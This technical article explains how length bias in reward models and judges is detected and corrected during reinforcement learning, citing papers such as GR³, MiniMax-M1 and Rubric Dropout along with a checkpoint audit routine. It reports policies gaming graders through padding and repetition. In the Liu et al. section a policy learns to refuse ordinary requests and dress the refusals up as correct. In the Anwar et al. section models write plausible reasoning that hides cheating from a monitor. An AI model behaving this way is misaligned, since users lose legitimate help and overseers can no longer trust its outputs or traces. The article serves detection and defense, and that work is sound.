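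They tested the corrections with best-of-16 selection. The grader scored every step, a solution's score was that of its worst step, and the solution with the highest score won. These are the results for solutions written by Llama-3-70B, graded by a process reward model trained on human labels:

| Corrections used | MATH500 accuracy | Selected length, in tokens | GSM-Plus accuracy | Selected length, in tokens |
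|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Joint training without penalty | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| Joint training with penalty | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

On MATH500, the full method got 22 more of the 500 problems right. The penalty alone shortened the selected solutions without making them more accurate, as one would expect from a correction that penalizes padding and reasoning alike. Joint training without the penalty produced 17 of the 22 extra correct answers while shortening the selected solutions by only 61 tokens. The benefit may therefore have come more from training a better grader than from favoring short solutions.

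The improvement was also largest on Llama's solutions. With the same grader, MATH500 accuracy rose from 37.0% to 37.2% on solutions from one of the two smaller models and from 30.4% to 31.4% on solutions from the other.

The drop from 556 to 313 tokens is harder to interpret because the sixteen candidates for each question were eight original solutions and eight versions that the researchers had lengthened without changing the content. The lengthened versions were about twice as long, so a grader could halve the selected length without affecting accuracy just by choosing an original over its lengthened version. The reduction would probably be smaller in a normal set of sixteen solutions.

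Because a solution's score is that of its worst step, the penalty applies to long steps, not long traces. A solution with a hundred short, useless steps could escape it. This didn't matter much in CoLD, which used a fixed set of solutions and didn't train a policy, but a policy in training could learn to break its padding into small steps. CoLD's graders returned only numbers, so the results may not hold for generative graders that reason before giving a verdict. The solutions were also only a few hundred tokens long, far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

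### Limiting length relative to the group

A developer can also leave the grader's score alone and make length cost something in training. Li, Lou and colleagues (March 2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply each reward by a factor that depends on how long the output is compared with others on the same question:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

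They call this Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. In mathematics they set α to 0.33, which gives a correct output a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length, and 0.60 at twice that length. A wrong output with a reward of 0 still gets 0 at any length, so the policy can't gain reward by making it shorter. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty did let the policy gain reward this way. At every penalty strength they tried, outputs quickly got shorter and performance fell.

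Rescaling correctly orders the two traces that the fixed penalty ranked wrongly. If the two form their own group, the average length is 1,650 tokens. The correct 3,000-token trace gets 0.95 / 1.6, or 0.59, and the wrong 300-token trace gets 0.45 / 1.06, or 0.42. Rescaling can still reverse the grader's ranking when the scores are closer. If the grader had given the wrong trace 0.65, its rescaled score would have been 0.61, higher than the correct trace's 0.59.

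Comparing an output's length only with others in its group lets hard questions have longer traces. In tests with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO reached 41.0% on AIME 2024, a limit of 4,000 tokens reduced this to 32.5%, and GR³ reached 44.0%. But another within-group method reduced accuracy by measuring length in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy questions the outputs are all about the same length, so a few extra tokens brought a large penalty. At the method's stronger setting, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for GRPO. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a policy trained this way wrote one line of reasoning and wrongly answered −2i.

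The main results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

In programming, outputs also became much shorter, while accuracy on the harder benchmark slipped from 42.4% with GRPO to 41.6%.

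Li and colleagues consider a hypothetical output with the group's highest reward and average length. They choose the largest α that would keep this output's advantage at or above zero in 99.9% of groups early in training. This protects a good output of typical length but not a long one. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are correct. One correct output is twice the average length, the wrong output is of average length, and the other 14 are equal in length. The group's average reward is about 0.71 and the long correct output gets 0.60, so training discourages a correct answer. When all 16 outputs are correct, the advantages depend only on length, and Li and colleagues drop such groups from training.

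The mathematics runs used known answers, so they show that GR³ can shorten traces but not that it can offset a grader's bias. The chat runs come closer to testing that, because their rewards came from a Skywork reward model. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, GRPO doubled the average reply on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³ the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score was slightly higher (92.8 against 90.6). α was only 0.00133, so a reply twice the average length lost about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This small difference was enough to hold length down, which is a good indication that GRPO can greatly amplify a grader's slight preference for padding.

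GR³ doesn't stop padding from raising the grader's score. If a grader rejects a wrong trace but accepts it once the policy has padded it to twice the average length, the reward rises from 0 to 0.60 with α at 0.33. That is less than the policy would get without the rescaling, but it still gives the policy an incentive to pad wrong traces.

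## Checking for exploited length during training

A grader can pass an audit before training and still reward padding later, because the policy keeps changing and may start to write in ways the audit didn't cover. The company MiniMax had this problem with M1, a reasoning model that can write up to 80,000 tokens per output. The technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes the length bias of MiniMax's graders.

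### What happened at MiniMax

MiniMax first trained M1 on mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, with rewards from fixed rules. It then gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks, with rewards from generative reward models. Some of these tasks had a known answer that a policy could phrase in many ways, so the grader compared the output with that answer and gave one of five grades. The rest, such as creative writing, had no single right answer. MiniMax gave each of them a reference answer, and the grader returned 1 if the output was better, 0 if the two were about equal, and −1 if it was worse.

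MiniMax chose the reference answers through a tournament that the grader scored. A grader that favored length would have tended to pick long references, and the policy would then have had to write even longer answers to beat them.

MiniMax found that its graders preferred longer outputs to shorter ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. It varied the length, source and quality of the graders' training examples, added adversarial examples to expose weaknesses, and refined the graders' architecture. It also measured their accuracy on human-labeled examples and how well they picked correct outputs from a set. These offline measures frequently failed to prevent length bias once a policy was training against the graders.

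MiniMax's main remedy was to monitor length during training, checking whether the policy was writing longer outputs to score higher with the grader without succeeding at more tasks or reasoning in more depth. When that happened, MiniMax immediately recalibrated the grader. It also used reward shaping, normalization and what it calls value clipping to prevent superficial features such as length from producing extreme rewards.

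*MiniMax-M1* gives no thresholds or measurements for its monitoring of length bias. It doesn't define depth of reasoning, explain how the recalibration worked, or distinguish long traces from long final answers. The account is good evidence that a team training a large model ran into length bias and couldn't remove it in advance, but it doesn't show how large the bias was or how well the monitoring worked.

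Clipping scores removes the reward for padding only when both traces reach the cap. With a cap of 0.90, a plain trace scoring 0.90 and a padded one scoring 0.92 get the same reward. But if they score 0.70 and 0.72, their rewards still differ, and GRPO can turn that small difference into a large advantage.

### What to record at each checkpoint

A developer can turn MiniMax's approach into a routine. At regular intervals, perhaps every 20 to 50 training steps, the developer saves a checkpoint of the policy and has it answer a fixed set of problems that training never uses. Keeping the set fixed means that harder problems can't be the reason for longer traces. The developer records:

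- the grader's average score
- accuracy, which a rule computes from known answers
- the length of the traces, including the longest tenth and the share that hit the limit, with separate figures for right and wrong traces
- repetition, such as the share of ten-word sequences that already appeared earlier in the same trace

Another model then compresses a sample of the traces, removing restatements but keeping every step and the final answer. The grader scores both versions, repeating the paired audit on the policy's current traces. If score and length rise but accuracy does not, the developer pauses training. If the compressed traces also score clearly lower than the originals, the developer retrains the grader.

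The measure of repetition is the easiest of these to evade, since the policy in Cheng and colleagues' experiment learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. MiniMax also found simple string matching ineffective. A model stuck in a loop gives each next token a probability close to 1, so MiniMax stopped any output in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99. This rule protects training from endless loops, but it can't stop a 2,500-token trace in which every step appears twice.

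### Two runs with the same score and length

In this invented example, two training runs start from the same policy. By the later checkpoint, both have the same average score and trace length, but accuracy has risen in only one.

| | Start of both runs | Run A, later | Run B, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's average score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | 51% | 51% | 62% |
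| Average trace length in tokens | 2,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Repeated ten-word sequences | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| Score after rewording at the same length | – | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Score after compression to about 2,000 tokens | – | 0.62 | 0.70 |

In run A, compression lowers the score by 0.10. Rewording alone lowers it by 0.01, so about 0.09 of the 0.12 gain comes from the extra text. The developer should stop this run. In run B, the extra text accounts for only about 0.02 of the gain, and the policy solves more problems. Training can continue, though the developer should check whether the 0.02 grows.

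The compressed traces matter because the score can rise while accuracy stays flat for reasons other than length. If the developer asked the grader to assess the reasoning, the score could rise because the policy reaches the same answers by sounder steps. In that case, the compressed traces in run A would have kept most of their higher score. They could also have kept it if the policy had exploited another weakness in the grader, such as a preference for a confident tone, but a length correction wouldn't solve that problem.

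Accuracy is also never perfectly flat, so the developer needs enough problems to tell whether it has really changed. With 400 problems and one output for each, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, or less if the developer compares the results problem by problem. That is precise enough for run A, where the grader's score rose by 0.12, because accuracy should have risen by about 12 points if the score tracked the probability of a correct answer. To question a rise of 0.04, the developer would need about 2,000 problems, which would reduce the margin to 3 points.

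### Growth that the grader didn't cause

Outputs can get longer without getting more accurate even when no model grades them. In the ordinary GRPO run that Li and colleagues compared with GR³, the rewards came from known answers, yet outputs on MATH500 grew by a quarter with no change in accuracy. A developer who looked only at those two figures would have wrongly suspected a model grader. Growth that the grader didn't cause could also occur in a run that uses one, so the compression test should come before any retraining.

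Raising the limit on output length can have a similar effect. As MiniMax raised M1's limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, wrong outputs grew much faster than right ones and often hit the limit first. The average length of all outputs would have hidden this difference. Late in each stage, the ends of outputs could turn into garbled text. MiniMax blamed the way its training algorithm normalized advantages and weighted tokens, not its graders.

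Averaging over different kinds of task can hide a problem as well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the lengths of a model's outputs after training with various rewards and prompts. On MATH500, every run averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the 466 of the original model. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, the runs that used a reward model differed much more:

| Prompts used in training with the reward model | Average length on AlpacaEval, in tokens |
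|---|---|
| None (original model) | 668 |
| Mathematics | 400 |
| Web | 528 |
| Mathematics and chat | 665 |
| Chat | 729 |

Only the run with chat prompts ended with longer replies than the original model, by about 9%. Still, replies were longer in runs with more open-ended training prompts, and a developer who tracked length only on mathematics would have missed this. The fixed set therefore needs open-ended prompts too. These have no known answers, so the developer has to replace accuracy with ratings from people or another judge.

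### Adding a stronger judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a second judge on medical and science questions. They trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which graded each output against written criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for grading every training output.

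At first, both judges' scores rose. On the medical questions, Claude's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The late outputs contained repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late output hit the length limit. A developer could have noticed this without a second judge by counting the outputs that were cut off. The cutoffs may also explain part of the drop in Claude's score, since an answer without an ending could miss some criteria.

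Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. But the effect of a length bias grows as the outputs get longer. If the second judge penalizes long answers, its score could fall even if the answers are no worse. If it shares the first judge's preference for length, the comparison won't reveal the exploitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that change with the policy could make this test misleading, so they also examined the outputs and the criteria on which the judges disagreed. A developer can run the paired audit on both judges before relying on the gap between their scores.

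*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier judges from different model families instead of one. It separates two causes of a misleading score. The training judge may give credit for criteria that the panel would reject, or the criteria themselves may be flawed. In the second case, even a strong judge that applies the criteria correctly can favor an answer that judges without the rubric rate as worse overall. If a rubric rewards "comprehensive coverage" in five different ways, the developer has to rewrite it, because retraining the grader won't stop the policy from writing more.

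### When the second judge is fooled too

A rising score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a model is improving. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to label about 164,000 examples, then trained smaller judges based on Qwen3 on those labels. They trained three chat models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, score the results.

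Some of the smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, and others reasoned first. Policies trained against the direct judges eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger direct judge only delayed the decline. Policies trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from both their judges and GPT-OSS-120B. Their GPT-OSS-120B scores rose most sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

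Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies and found throughout that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look correct. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

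Testing the judges before training wouldn't have revealed the difference. The largest direct judge, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100). Yet only the policy trained against the reasoning judge scored well when GPT-OSS-120B graded it.

The reasoning judges had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they may share its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues skipped this imitation step, the policies fooled only the judge they trained against. A second judge is therefore less useful as a check if the training judge learned from it. The policies' success against GPT-4.1 shows that even an unrelated judge may not be enough.

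The usual signs of padding might not have appeared here, because the policies weren't reasoning models and a limit of 2,048 tokens kept their outputs short. If such a policy also refused problems with known answers, its accuracy on them would drop, which would expose it. If it refused only open-ended requests, someone would have to read the outputs to notice. A few dozen at each checkpoint would probably have been enough, since the policy used the same trick every time.

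### Why longer traces may mean more work, or less

Some researchers check whether a policy is padding by comparing right and wrong traces. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each by training a small model on grade-school mathematics. The most successful one counted the lines of the trace, giving 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one. It did not check the answer, though other rewards in the same run did.

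This seems to encourage padding, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined the trained model's outputs on 1,319 test problems. Correct traces were longer than incorrect ones (an average of 6.47 lines against 5.51) and had a higher density of arithmetic steps (0.63 against 0.51). They reason that if the model had been padding with empty lines, the two groups would have looked alike or the incorrect traces would have been longer.

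The comparison can't rule out padding that affects all traces equally. Suppose correct traces need 4.47 lines and wrong ones 3.51, and the policy adds two useless lines to each. The averages become 6.47 and 5.51, exactly the figures in the audit. Comparing traces on the same problems before and after training would expose this, as would checking whether removing those lines loses anything. The reward stops increasing at three lines, so a policy that writes six gains no reward from padding further. The result is reassuring about this rule, but it is little evidence about a model grader whose score keeps rising with length.

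Longer traces don't necessarily reflect more thinking. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. In some runs, the model got extra reward if a monitor found no sign of cheating in its trace. These runs produced the longest outputs for both model sizes compared. The models had learned to write plausible reasoning while still cheating. This experiment didn't measure length bias, because the monitor judged whether the traces were honest rather than how good the reasoning was.

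In another of their experiments, the model got extra reward for solving an equation while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Its outputs shrank from about 150 tokens to 100 because it left steps out. Pressure on the trace can therefore make it longer or shorter, and a developer should investigate a sudden drop in length as well as a rise. An alarm triggered only by growth would miss a collapse to very short outputs, like the one to "Thought process:".

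### Retraining the grader

Once the compression test has confirmed the problem, the developer needs new training examples for the grader. The obvious source is the policy's current traces, in plain and padded versions, with labels that don't depend on the old grader. After retraining the grader, the developer repeats the paired audit and returns the policy to a checkpoint from before the score and accuracy diverged. If training continues from a later checkpoint instead, the policy will keep padding its traces until training with the new grader removes the behavior. The new grader may also use a different scale, so it should rescore saved outputs from earlier checkpoints before anyone compares the averages.

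*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from Alibaba, describes a way to keep a grader up to date throughout training by updating it on the policy's latest outputs. The policy writes critiques of pairs of answers. People have also written critiques for part of the data, and another model compares the policy's critiques with theirs. At each step, the results of this comparison update a learned grader, which then scores the policy's critiques that have no human counterpart.

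This requires sound labels. When this policy began to repeat its critiques, its outputs became excessively long and its verdicts got worse, which is the pattern the checkpoint routine should catch. But the comparison with human critiques rewarded the repetition. Until the researchers corrected the comparison, updating the learned grader with its results could have trained the grader to reward repetition too.

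Changing the grader's prompt is quicker than retraining, but it may not work. Liu and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to target the false refusals, and the grader still failed to detect them.

A harsh length penalty added in a hurry could do more damage than the padding. Three of the 50 reward functions that Ahmadi and colleagues tested nearly destroyed the model's performance, including one that rewarded traces within a certain range of lengths. With that reward, the model scored 0.17 on a measure that combines correct answers with the required format, compared with 0.61 without any of the new rewards. The researchers blame strong penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct.

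### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang and colleagues also tried to make shortcuts less rewarding from the start. Their method, rubric dropout, randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of the criteria for each prompt and draws a new selection at every training step. All outputs for the same prompt are graded on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

Suppose a padded answer beats the others only on the criterion "is thorough," while another answer is better on six points of substance. If dropout randomly removes half the criteria at each step, the padded answer loses its whole advantage about half the time, while the other answer usually keeps about three of its six points. Averaged over many steps, dropout only scales the differences between answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely undoes that scaling. But a single criterion can no longer reward the same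 habit as reliably. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

The table gives Claude's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
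| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria missing, the science score fell 16 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21 or 22 points without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same, so stopping at the right checkpoint would have helped more than dropout did. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small medical differences are uncertain. But dropout at one rate or the other also raised the late scores of the two smaller policies on both subjects.

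Dropout helps less when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward detail, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group together, which removes all three half the time. It improved Claude's scores further at every model size. A developer worried about length could group the criteria that longer answers tend to satisfy, although Yang and colleagues grouped theirs by similar wording.

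### Testing the alarm

A developer can't tell from an ordinary training run whether a check detected exploitation late, because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by adding known biases to the reward and then locating the step at which the policy starts to exploit them. It also proposes an AI agent that searches the training logs for this step.

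The same idea would work for length. In a small trial run, the developer adds a bonus to the grader's score, say 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens, and records how much longer the traces get before the checkpoint routine raises an alarm. If the traces double in length before the alarm, the developer can check more often or use more held-out problems. In the trial, problems with known answers should appear only in the fixed test set, because mixing them into the training rewards can limit the exploitation that the alarm is supposed to detect.
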